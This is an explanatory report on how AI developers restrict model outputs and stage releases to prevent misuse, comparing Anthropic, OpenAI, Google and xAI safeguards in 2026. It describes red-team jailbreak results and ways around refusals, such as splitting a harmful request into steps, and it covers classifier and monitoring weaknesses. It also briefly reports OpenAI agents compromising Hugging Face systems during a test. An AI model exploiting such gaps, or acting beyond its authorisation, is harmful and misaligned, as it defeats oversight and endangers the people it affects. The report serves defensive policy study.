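# How well AI developers' output restrictions and staged releases prevent misuse

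## What the measures are and what it would mean for them to work

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build AI models that can write software, search programs for security flaws and answer advanced questions in biology. Most people use these models through a website or a programming interface, while the model itself stays on the company's machines. The company can therefore try to prevent misuse by restricting what the model produces and by choosing who gets access to it and when. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes".

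Output restrictions and staged releases both depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, it cannot enforce restrictions or withdraw the release. Anderljung and Hazell point out that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter with trivial effort.

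### Restrictions on output

An output restriction is any measure that stops a deployed model from giving certain help. The simplest is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model on examples of requests to decline, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, concedes in its report on these measures that this training changes the model's surface behaviour but doesn't remove the underlying ability. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its restrictions, and a universal jailbreak does so for a whole class of forbidden requests.

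Developers therefore put filters around the model, such as safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic, for instance, runs classifiers that screen requests to its Claude Fable 5 model for hazardous biology tasks. When a request is blocked, the user may get no answer. According to Anthropic's help pages, this happens on the Fable models when someone tries to extract the model's reasoning. More often, the system uses a fallback, sending the blocked request to a less capable model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged questions on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user of the switch.

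Classifiers make mistakes, and a developer has some choice about which kind. Anthropic deliberately tuned Fable 5's classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones got through. That band is the safety margin, and each harmless request the classifiers block is a false positive. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI triggered them in launch week by asking "What is protein?"

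### Release in stages

Staged release means making a model available in steps, so that the developer can find problems before taking the next one. The steps can be based on model size, as when OpenAI published smaller versions of its language model GPT-2 before the full one in 2019. They can also be based on function. A developer might open a chat window first and let customers retrain the model on their own data only later. Other releases start with a limited group of users. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went first to selected cybersecurity and enterprise customers (Gulf News, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Paid ChatGPT users and outside software developers were to follow over the next week (Horne, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

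Some stages of a staged release have no fixed end. One example is trusted access, which gives vetted users a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public cannot have. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. When asked for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, the default GPT-5.5 declines and offers defensive checks instead. For a verified defender, the model provides the demonstration but declines to run it against a live system. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers for specialised authorised work such as penetration testing, will do that. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend a large gain in ability, so the levels differ mostly in their restrictions.

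Developers choose how widely to grant access. In April 2026, only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), while OpenAI was trying to give many more verified defenders access to its own cyber tools.

### Why developers use the two together

Output restrictions limit what a user can get from a model, while staged release limits who can use it and when. Developers combine them because much of the relevant knowledge is dual use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of someone asking for the most effective ways to hack a particular network, which a security professional and a criminal would ask in the same words. A developer that knows nothing about the user has to either refuse the professional or help the criminal. Vetting users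 gives the developer some of the missing information.

Anthropic's June 2026 launch combined output restrictions with a staged release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with the classifiers on, and gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It also planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

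Staging a release also gives a developer time to improve its safeguards. Anthropic confined Mythos Preview to a limited group in April, then spent the following months working on classifiers it considered strong enough for a general release. Staging also lets the developer watch how a few users behave before many arrive, which the Frontier Model Forum gives as a main reason for doing it. But a thief who takes over a vetted account inherits its privileges, so OpenAI requires phishing-resistant logins from individuals who use its most permissive cyber models.

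### Four conditions for preventing a harm

A blocked request is not yet a prevented harm. Four things have to be true before a restriction can take credit for one:

1. Someone tries to misuse this model.
2. The restriction stops them.
3. They do not get the same help elsewhere.
4. They would have succeeded with that help and failed without it.

A new capability may not attract attempts at misuse. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) traces the path from a new capability to lasting harm, using voice cloning as its example. Malicious people have to know of the capability, believe it will help them, have the skill and resources to turn it into a weapon, and get good enough returns to carry on. A capability that nobody has misused so far could be anywhere along this path, so the absence of misuse is weak evidence that it is harmless.

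Safeguards can make misuse harder without preventing it entirely. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this difficulty by the time misuse takes. Hired testers try to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how many they fulfil in a given amount of time, adding time for the account bans a real user would face. This produces a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent, rather than a single block rate.

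The third condition concerns whether a blocked user can get the same help from another model or source. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use the term "counterfactual possession" for when an attacker would have acquired the knowledge anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) uses a framework based on the same comparison, the risk a model adds to the risk from tools that misusers already have.

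The fourth condition is about uplift, or how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with the other tools that person has. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that published research helps most in a "Goldilocks zone" of skill, among people who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. The same is true of models, because less skilled people fail even with the answer and experts do not need it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that risk models for misuse should separate the harm that would happen without AI from the harm that AI adds.

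Clymer and colleagues turn most of this into a formula. The expected harm per year, R, is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from a success, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The developer works out R for a world without the model and again for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the uplift in expected harm.

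Safeguards enter by way of p(t). Suppose a novice can put Q useful requests per day to an unrestricted model, so that r requests take r/Q days, and that getting those requests past the safeguards takes a further E(r) days. Then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

A restriction delays the point at which people reach the same chance of success, and some will give up before then. It can therefore help even if people can get around it. The calculation has no separate term for substitution, and accounts for it only if the experts count other available AI models when they estimate what would happen without this one. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say the argument is hard to make where a few requests are enough to cause great harm.

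### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people try to misuse a model and 10% of them would cause harm only if they had the kind of help it gives. With no restriction, 100 people would cause harm.

Now the developer adds a restriction that stops 950 of the 1,000 people. Of those 950, 570 get equally good help elsewhere and 380 get none. Ten per cent of 380 is 38, so a restriction that blocks 95% of people prevents 38 of the 100 harms, or 38%. The other 62 still happen, with 5 caused by the 50 people who got past the restriction and 57 by the 570 who got help elsewhere.

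The percentage is the block rate multiplied by the share of blocked people who find no substitute, 0.95 × 0.40. Changing one figure at a time gives a feel for what matters:

| Attempts stopped | Stopped people who find equal help elsewhere | Harms prevented, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 38 |
| 99% | 60% | about 40 |
| 95% | 30% | about 67 |
| 95% | 90% | about 10 |

Cutting the filter's failure rate from 5% to 1% prevents hardly any more harms here, while halving substitution prevents almost 30 more. The share of people who need the help, here 10%, affects the number of harms prevented but not the percentage. If only 1% needed it, the same restriction would prevent about 4 harms out of 10.

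The example probably overstates the restriction's benefit because it treats everyone as equally dangerous, whereas the people who get past a restriction are likely to be more skilled and determined than the rest. If the 50 who got through accounted for 20 of the 100 harms, the restriction would prevent 32. The example also covers only a single moment. As other models catch up, the 380 people with no alternative become fewer, and the restriction loses value even if nobody ever defeats it. But the example also understates the benefit by leaving out whatever defenders repair in the meantime, which is the main reason to stage a release.

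### Four views

Developers tend to argue that layers of restriction make misuse too difficult for most people who would try it. Anthropic accepts that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can step in before anyone uses them at scale. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise sets the goal of making access to dangerous capabilities "difficult or unappealing". Clymer and colleagues provide some support for this approach with a simulation, using illustrative parameters, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. Because novices in the simulation need months to make use of the jailbreak, the risk takes three months to cross the danger threshold, which is long enough for a developer that reacts within one month.

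Others value restrictions more for delaying access than for blocking it. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that once anyone has reached a given capability, the cost of matching it falls so fast that lasting restrictions become ever more invasive and less effective. Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer", to be used for improving defences. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. Early access lets the bank make repairs before the attack begins, but delaying access for everyone else has drawbacks. Depending on how large they are, the best policy may be withholding, staged access or immediate release.

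Sceptics answer that restrictions prevent little misuse, because misusers will go elsewhere, and that they burden legitimate users. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, say open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather invest in resilience, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, though they grant that restricted access might help in the short run. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, add that controlling access becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Shevlane and Dafoe had already objected to one version of this reasoning, in which researchers publish because someone else soon will. If every researcher reasons this way, none will hold back, so Shevlane and Dafoe would rather each researcher ask what decision the whole field should adopt.

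The remaining view is that a developer should not judge whether its own release is safe, because it earns money from that release. In 2019, Ovadya and Whittlestone called for outside institutions to support release decisions and warned of "defectors" who gain an advantage by ignoring the restraint that others show. Governments have since become involved. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI began its GPT-5.6 release in June 2026 with a small group of partners at the US government's request. Who should judge releases remains unsettled, and Kapoor and Narayanan fear that government control over them would keep expanding.

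A person could hold several of these views at once, and much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about how many hours it takes to get past a current safeguard, and whether those who would do harm have that much time. They also disagree about how soon equivalent help becomes available elsewhere, and whether misusers switch to it. The case for staged release depends on whether defenders fix much during the head start, and the complaint about the burden of filters depends on how much legitimate work they block. Whether developers can be trusted with the decision depends partly on how often their judgements before a release have proved correct afterwards.

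## How developers decide what a model may not produce

Developers who rely on output restrictions expect them to work well enough together, but do not expect any single one to hold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this "defense in depth", in which every safeguard has gaps but someone who gets past one still has to deal with the others. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* adds that cybersecurity affects almost every field, so neither restricting knowledge nor vetting users would be enough alone.

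Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards. Its product head, Dianne Na Penn, said the company released the model then because it was "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place" (Fortune, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026).

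### From a capability test to a written policy

A developer first needs to know what the model can do without its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models therefore reports some results for Mythos 5, to show the underlying ability, and others for Fable 5, to show what the public gets. On tests of skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), Mythos 5 scored far above the older Claude Opus 4.8 but only modestly above Mythos Preview. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known weapons but judged that it fell short of the threshold for novel ones. Anthropic says this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thinks the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

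Such tests quickly become outdated. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data had included some of the material, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI also had experts test Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

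The developer then compares the results with a threshold it set beforehand. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, with no human help.
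- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating requires them during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The safeguards have to "sufficiently" minimise the risk, which leaves a lot of room for judgement about when they are good enough.

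Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report that twelve companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account.

Developers usually leave dangerous knowledge in a model and write a policy on what the model may do with it. The Frontier Model Forum explains why its members mostly don't rely on removing the knowledge instead. They can remove dangerous documents from the training data, but much of the same material is useful for developing vaccines or defending networks, and a model can sometimes infer what is missing from what remains. Researchers have also tried to make a trained model "unlearn" a subject, but a small amount of further training may bring the knowledge back.

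Anthropic's general policy covers topics from election integrity to child safety. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company weighs physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, as well as harm to individual autonomy, then asks outside specialists to find where the policy fails. Before the 2024 US election, for example, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue helped Anthropic look for cases where Claude might give voters outdated information. Anthropic responded by adding a banner that pointed users to authoritative sources, so testing a policy doesn't always lead to a refusal.

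### The layers in order

The model's training is the first safeguard applied to a request. Developers show the model examples of refusals and reward it for answers that people prefer or that another AI system selects using written principles. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is also trained so that it can decline a wider range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk.

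Anthropic builds its safety classifiers from Claude models, by giving them instructions or training them further, and runs several at once, each looking for a different kind of harm. As Anthropic described the system in 2025, it could respond to a positive result by adding instructions that steered Claude's answer away from spam or malware, and it stopped the answer altogether only in a narrow set of cases. Fable 5's new classifiers are stricter, since they block the model's answer and trigger the fallback to Opus 4.8.

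Monitoring can detect misuse that shows up only across many requests from the same account. Anthropic has software summarise each exchange, then looks for patterns across the summaries. Its staff also watch hacker forums and compare activity on Claude with outside reports of attacks. The company can use what they find to warn or ban users and to learn what its classifiers missed. Because monitoring cannot take back an answer that a user has already received, it does more against a fraud or hacking campaign that needs weeks of help than against someone who needs one dangerous instruction.

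### Four classes of cybersecurity request

Anthropic published the rules for Fable 5's cyber classifiers when it brought the model back in July, after a suspension of more than two weeks under US export controls. The classifiers sort requests into four classes.

| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware or other malware; sabotaging power or water systems; moving stolen data to an attacker | Block |
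| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to test it); writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that existing tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing security updates; studying how existing malware works | Allow |

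Anthropic acknowledges that all security skills are dual use to some degree. Defenders regularly practise some of the activities it prohibits, such as evading detection software. Anthropic prohibits these activities because they help attackers far more than defenders and are common in real attacks. A separate category, high-risk dual use, includes much of the daily work of security professionals. Decisions about this category depend on who is doing the work and whether they have permission.

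Whether a search for software flaws counts as high-risk or low-risk depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model can find, but it wants defenders to use Fable 5 to find the rest. As competitors' models improve, more searches should therefore count as low-risk. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that found Log4Shell just before then would have given an attacker something new, but finding it today would add nothing because every security scanner detects it.

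The safety margin lies mostly in the low-risk class and extends into the benign one. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin catches more harmful requests and gives Anthropic some room for error when someone finds a jailbreak. If the jailbreak moves the effective boundary only a little, the user gains access to requests that were probably harmless, and the more dangerous ones stay blocked.

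The fallback to Opus 4.8 still gives users some help, up to the level Anthropic had already made public. On Anthropic's cyber evaluations, Fable 5 with its classifiers on performs about as well as Opus 4.8. When Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws in June, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same ones. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains the fallback by reporting that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, which is too strong as a general rule.

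### Three requests

If a programmer asks Fable 5 why a payment form keeps crashing, the model should answer, because debugging is on the benign list. But the classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If it flags this one, the programmer sees a notice and gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which is probably good enough for a broken form. If the program were malware, the request would be prohibited, because Anthropic bans debugging malware as well as writing it.

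Anthropic wants to allow a request to search a program for security flaws if other models could find those flaws, and to block it if only a top expert could. The request may not show which case applies, because the user doesn't know what flaws the program contains. A classifier that checks the answer has more information, but with a wide safety margin the system will often block the search. Opus 4.8 then takes over and may well find the simpler flaws, which is roughly the outcome Anthropic wants. If the user then asks for an exploit, the classifiers should block that too. Monitoring can later help distinguish a company checking its own code from an account that searches many strangers' software.

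The final example is a request for ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Anthropic trains its models to recognise attempts to generate malicious code, so Fable 5 should refuse without help from the classifiers. If unusual wording gets past that training, the classifiers may still catch the request or the answer. If they do, the request would go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model with its own refusal training. A user who tries repeatedly can lose their account.

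The ransomware case is the easiest of the three for the classifiers if the user asks for it openly. But ordinary backup software also contains code that encrypts files, and the Frontier Model Forum lists breaking a harmful request into steps among the known ways around refusal training. Developers depend more on monitoring that considers many requests together to counter that approach. For example, OpenAI has widened the context that its monitoring covers for high-risk users of Astra.

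### Training a classifier from written rules

A classifier learns from examples, and for a long time people had to label most of them by hand. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), Markov and colleagues at OpenAI defined categories such as hateful content and self-harm, had people label text according to the definitions, and searched real traffic for rare cases worth labelling. This works, but changing the rules requires new labels, and the most dangerous subjects have few real examples to label.

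In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which used a written list of principles to help train a model. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers in light of the principles, and the researchers trained it on the revised answers. Meta's Llama Guard, which Inan and colleagues introduced in 2023, was instead a filter separate from the model. Its instructions included the list of forbidden categories, so other developers could change the list without retraining the filter.

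Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic combined written principles with a separate filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Their method works as follows:

1. The developer writes rules describing both forbidden and permitted content. In Anthropic's example, a recipe for mustard is fine and a recipe for mustard gas is not.
2. A language model writes large numbers of requests and answers that fit each rule.
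3. The developer multiplies these examples by having software translate them, rephrase them and put them into the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The developer trains one classifier on the requests and another on the answers, and uses a collection of harmless text to keep false positives down.

The permitted examples matter as much as the forbidden ones because, without them, a classifier could learn to block everything that mentions chemistry. The classifier that checks answers updates its estimate with each new word or part of a word, so the system can stop an answer partway through. When the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and train again without waiting for people to label them.

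An answer can look harmless until one sees the question, so the newer classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) judges the two together. To save computing power, the system screens all traffic with a lightweight check on the model's internal activity and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI also added classifiers that use the model's internal activity. In 2025 it had released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open-weight classifiers that take a written policy along with the text and reason about whether the text violates it. A developer can change the policy without retraining them, but because they reason, they need more time and computing power than a small trained classifier.

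Anthropic trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers to tell the four classes apart, so the published list gives a fair idea of the rules the classifiers apply. Anthropic can also revise a classifier quickly. Within about two weeks of the Amazon report, it had trained one that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

### What other developers restrict, and why

OpenAI gives reasons similar to Anthropic's and layers its safeguards in much the same order: trained refusal, then classifiers, then detection after the fact. The main difference is that Anthropic sorts requests into four classes, while OpenAI also varies Astra's refusals by how risky it considers the user.

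OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers a model's whole life. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the stages as research, use by employees and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and outside parties test the misuse protections of the most capable models. OpenAI said it had held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when they needed more time to meet its standards. Much of the document concerns models acting without authorisation rather than misuse, because OpenAI wrote it after its AI agents compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July.

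Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also starts from capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. The September 2025 version has levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and it added one for harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model that reaches one of the misuse levels, Google reviews a written argument that the safeguards are adequate. A few months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and left it to other rules, including a restriction on using its tools for political campaigning. The law has since reduced this difference between the companies. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to match legal requirements in California and the European Union, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes harmful manipulation among the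 risks that developers must assess.

xAI, the developer of Grok, expressed its standard in another way. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set a target for the finished product, under which the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests in xAI's tests. The company applied filters to biological and chemical weapons. Elsewhere it aimed to refuse requests that showed a clear intent to break the law, while avoiding refusals on subjects that are merely controversial. An outsider can check a target of this kind more easily than a promise to minimise risk sufficiently. But the result depends heavily on which requests the company puts in the test, and 1 in 20 is a generous allowance if one answer is enough to do harm.

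Developers also restrict some uses that have little to do with weapons or hacking. Fable 5's classifiers cover distillation, in which someone trains another model on Fable 5's answers, and work on building frontier language models. Anthropic says it worries that Fable 5 could speed up rivals who build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the restriction legitimate but suggests that competition is part of the motive. Anthropic first planned to alter such requests without telling the user, but after a strong public reaction it switched within 48 hours to the visible fallback it uses elsewhere. Users can't easily object to a restriction, or switch providers because of it, if it silently makes the answers worse.

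### Whether the layers fail independently

Layered safeguards work best when they have different weaknesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of harmful requests get past a model's training and 5% would get past its classifiers alone. If the failures are unrelated, only 0.5% get past both. If instead half of the requests that get past the training also get past the classifiers, 5% get past both, and the training adds nothing because it stops none of the requests that the classifiers miss.

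There are reasons to expect a model's training and its classifiers to share some weaknesses. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, so wording that misleads Claude may mislead them too. Someone looking for a jailbreak also keeps trying prompts until one gets past both, in effect searching for weaknesses they share. The method in the Amazon report got answers from Fable 5 despite both its training and its classifiers, although Anthropic says those answers involved only routine defensive work.

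Developers can reduce the overlap in what their safeguards miss by using layers that rely on different information. A classifier that monitors the model's internal activity may detect a dangerous subject even when odd wording hides it in the text. Account monitoring uses the pattern of requests over time, which a clever prompt does little to disguise. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the layers both separately and together, partly because components that work in isolation can fail in combination. If a company publishes only separate scores for its refusals and its classifiers, outsiders can't tell how well the two work together.

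### Whether misusers lack skill and patience

Developers also assume that most people who try to misuse a model will give up if it takes long enough. This is plausible for casual users who want to see what the model will say, but less so for the well-resourced attackers that Anthropic found Mythos 5 could significantly help without safeguards. These attackers can hire people who are good at jailbreaks and give them months to work, so the restrictions may work best against people who would do the least harm with the model's help.

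Skill at getting past safeguards is also different from skill at hacking or biology, and Anthropic scores the two separately when it rates a jailbreak's severity. A talented jailbreaker with no other expertise could publish a technique, and attackers who would never have found it could then copy it. The assumption about limited skill therefore holds only while good jailbreaks stay rare or private, which depends on the developer fixing them before they spread. Anthropic seems to recognise this. It counts a jailbreak as more serious if people can easily find it, invites researchers to report new ones through HackerOne, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

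### Whether a dangerous request looks dangerous

Critics of classifiers argue that dual-use requests differ only in who is asking, so no amount of training will teach a classifier to separate the legitimate ones from the harmful ones. Anthropic largely agrees when the dual use is high-risk. It blocks penetration testing on Fable 5 because the text of a request doesn't establish who is doing the work or under what authority, and anyone can claim to be a professional.

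The objection is much weaker at the two ends of Anthropic's list, because few people have a good reason to ask for working ransomware and few attackers gain much from help with a crashing payment form. Many real requests also contain some evidence of intent, such as a named victim or stolen passwords. The objection still shows that a better classifier won't solve the problem in the middle of the list, where Anthropic has chosen to turn many honest users away. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic made the same choice for Fable 5.1, the September successor, which again has a restricted public version and a less restricted one for selected users.

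The alternative is to find out more about the user, as OpenAI does with its tiers of trusted access. Astra's stricter treatment of high-risk accounts is a rougher version of this, since it relies on inferences about the user instead of credentials. Neither approach fully establishes whether the user has permission for a particular task. A genuine penetration tester may be allowed to attack one company's network but not another's, so a developer can verify the tester once but would have to check permission for every job.

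## How much effort it takes to get past the restrictions

The usual test of safeguards is red-teaming, in which testers try to get forbidden help from a model and record how long it takes and how much they get. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, draws on two years of this work. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions roughly as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

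### From ten minutes to seven hours

Getting past the restrictions now takes longer, at least for some models. The institute compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak for the first model, and it succeeded 98% of the time. For the second, an expert took more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, to invent a new jailbreak, which succeeded 89% of the time. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

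However, ten minutes is how long it took to look up an existing method, while seven hours is how long it took to invent a new one. If someone had published the new method, the next person could probably have applied it in minutes. The comparison suggests that public methods no longer worked well on the second model, which is a gain, but it doesn't mean that everyone who misuses that model needs seven hours to do it.

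Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended subjects. On one model, the institute needed 5 hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests and 10 minutes to find one for other harmful requests. For the same biological requests, it needed 30 minutes on one recent model and more than ten times as long on another developer's recent model. An open-weight model took 20 minutes, compared with 5 hours for a well-defended closed one. Some systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

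This is partly because developers build some filters for one subject only. Subjects with few harmless uses are also easier to block, because blocking them harms fewer customers.

The AI Security Institute attributes the gains mostly to the effort developers put into building and testing defences. It found almost no link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack in results from a public competition (R² = 0.097, meaning that ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), the institute's Xander Davies also credits investment in engineering. Training a more capable model therefore doesn't by itself improve protection.

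### Fable 5 before and after launch

Anthropic made the strongest claim of 2026 in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model.

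SC Media reports that the UK institute tested the launch version of Fable 5 and, within a few hours, had a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it had extended the method to malicious tasks with several steps, but it did not get the model through a complete long attack. The institute called these interim results from a short testing period and warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

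Both accounts can be true if "universal" means covering a wide range of hacking tasks from start to finish. But someone who read only Anthropic's statement would probably underestimate how far the testers got.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, also tested Fable 5, both before and after Anthropic added a classifier in response to Amazon's finding. On the day the government lifted its export controls, Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is some evidence that the safeguards impressed a government tester, but Anthropic didn't say how many hours the testers spent or how often they succeeded, so outsiders can't compare the result with other tests.

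### OpenAI's models

The UK institute has repeatedly bypassed OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards. It found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI reports in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits, with no apparent loss of skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

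OpenAI had also run an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using over 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, so the jailbreak hardly impaired the model. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after further fixes, 0%.

A few experts found in hours what a very large automated search had apparently missed. The experts had help that an ordinary attacker lacks, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. Even so, the contrast is a reason to be cautious about any claim based on the amount of testing, because thousands of hours of testing can still miss the approach that works.

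OpenAI reports a large improvement with its next major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives refusal rates for a fixed set of known jailbreak prompts, with the classifiers switched off so that only the model's training counts:

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Severe biology | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

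The older model's figures look very poor partly because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat older models. Astra's figures are more informative because half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training.

On the full system, four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's internal searches did find new ones that got help with developing exploits, and the company says it has put fixes in place. The testing group SecureBio ran a simpler test of whether the safeguards refuse the biology requests they should. Astra refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. When SecureBio tested Sol, it noted that answers to requests that should have been refused vary a lot in how risky they are.

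For the UK AI Security Institute's later *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the testers switched off the cyber safeguards to see what the models could do, so the results don't show how much effort it takes to get past those safeguards.

### The same attacks on four developers' models

Each of these tests used its own methods, which makes developers hard to compare. The research non-profit FAR.AI tried to fix this in July 2026 with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, built software that recombines them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, then estimated what an attacker using the same software would spend to find one.

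| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all subjects; $24 for cybersecurity |

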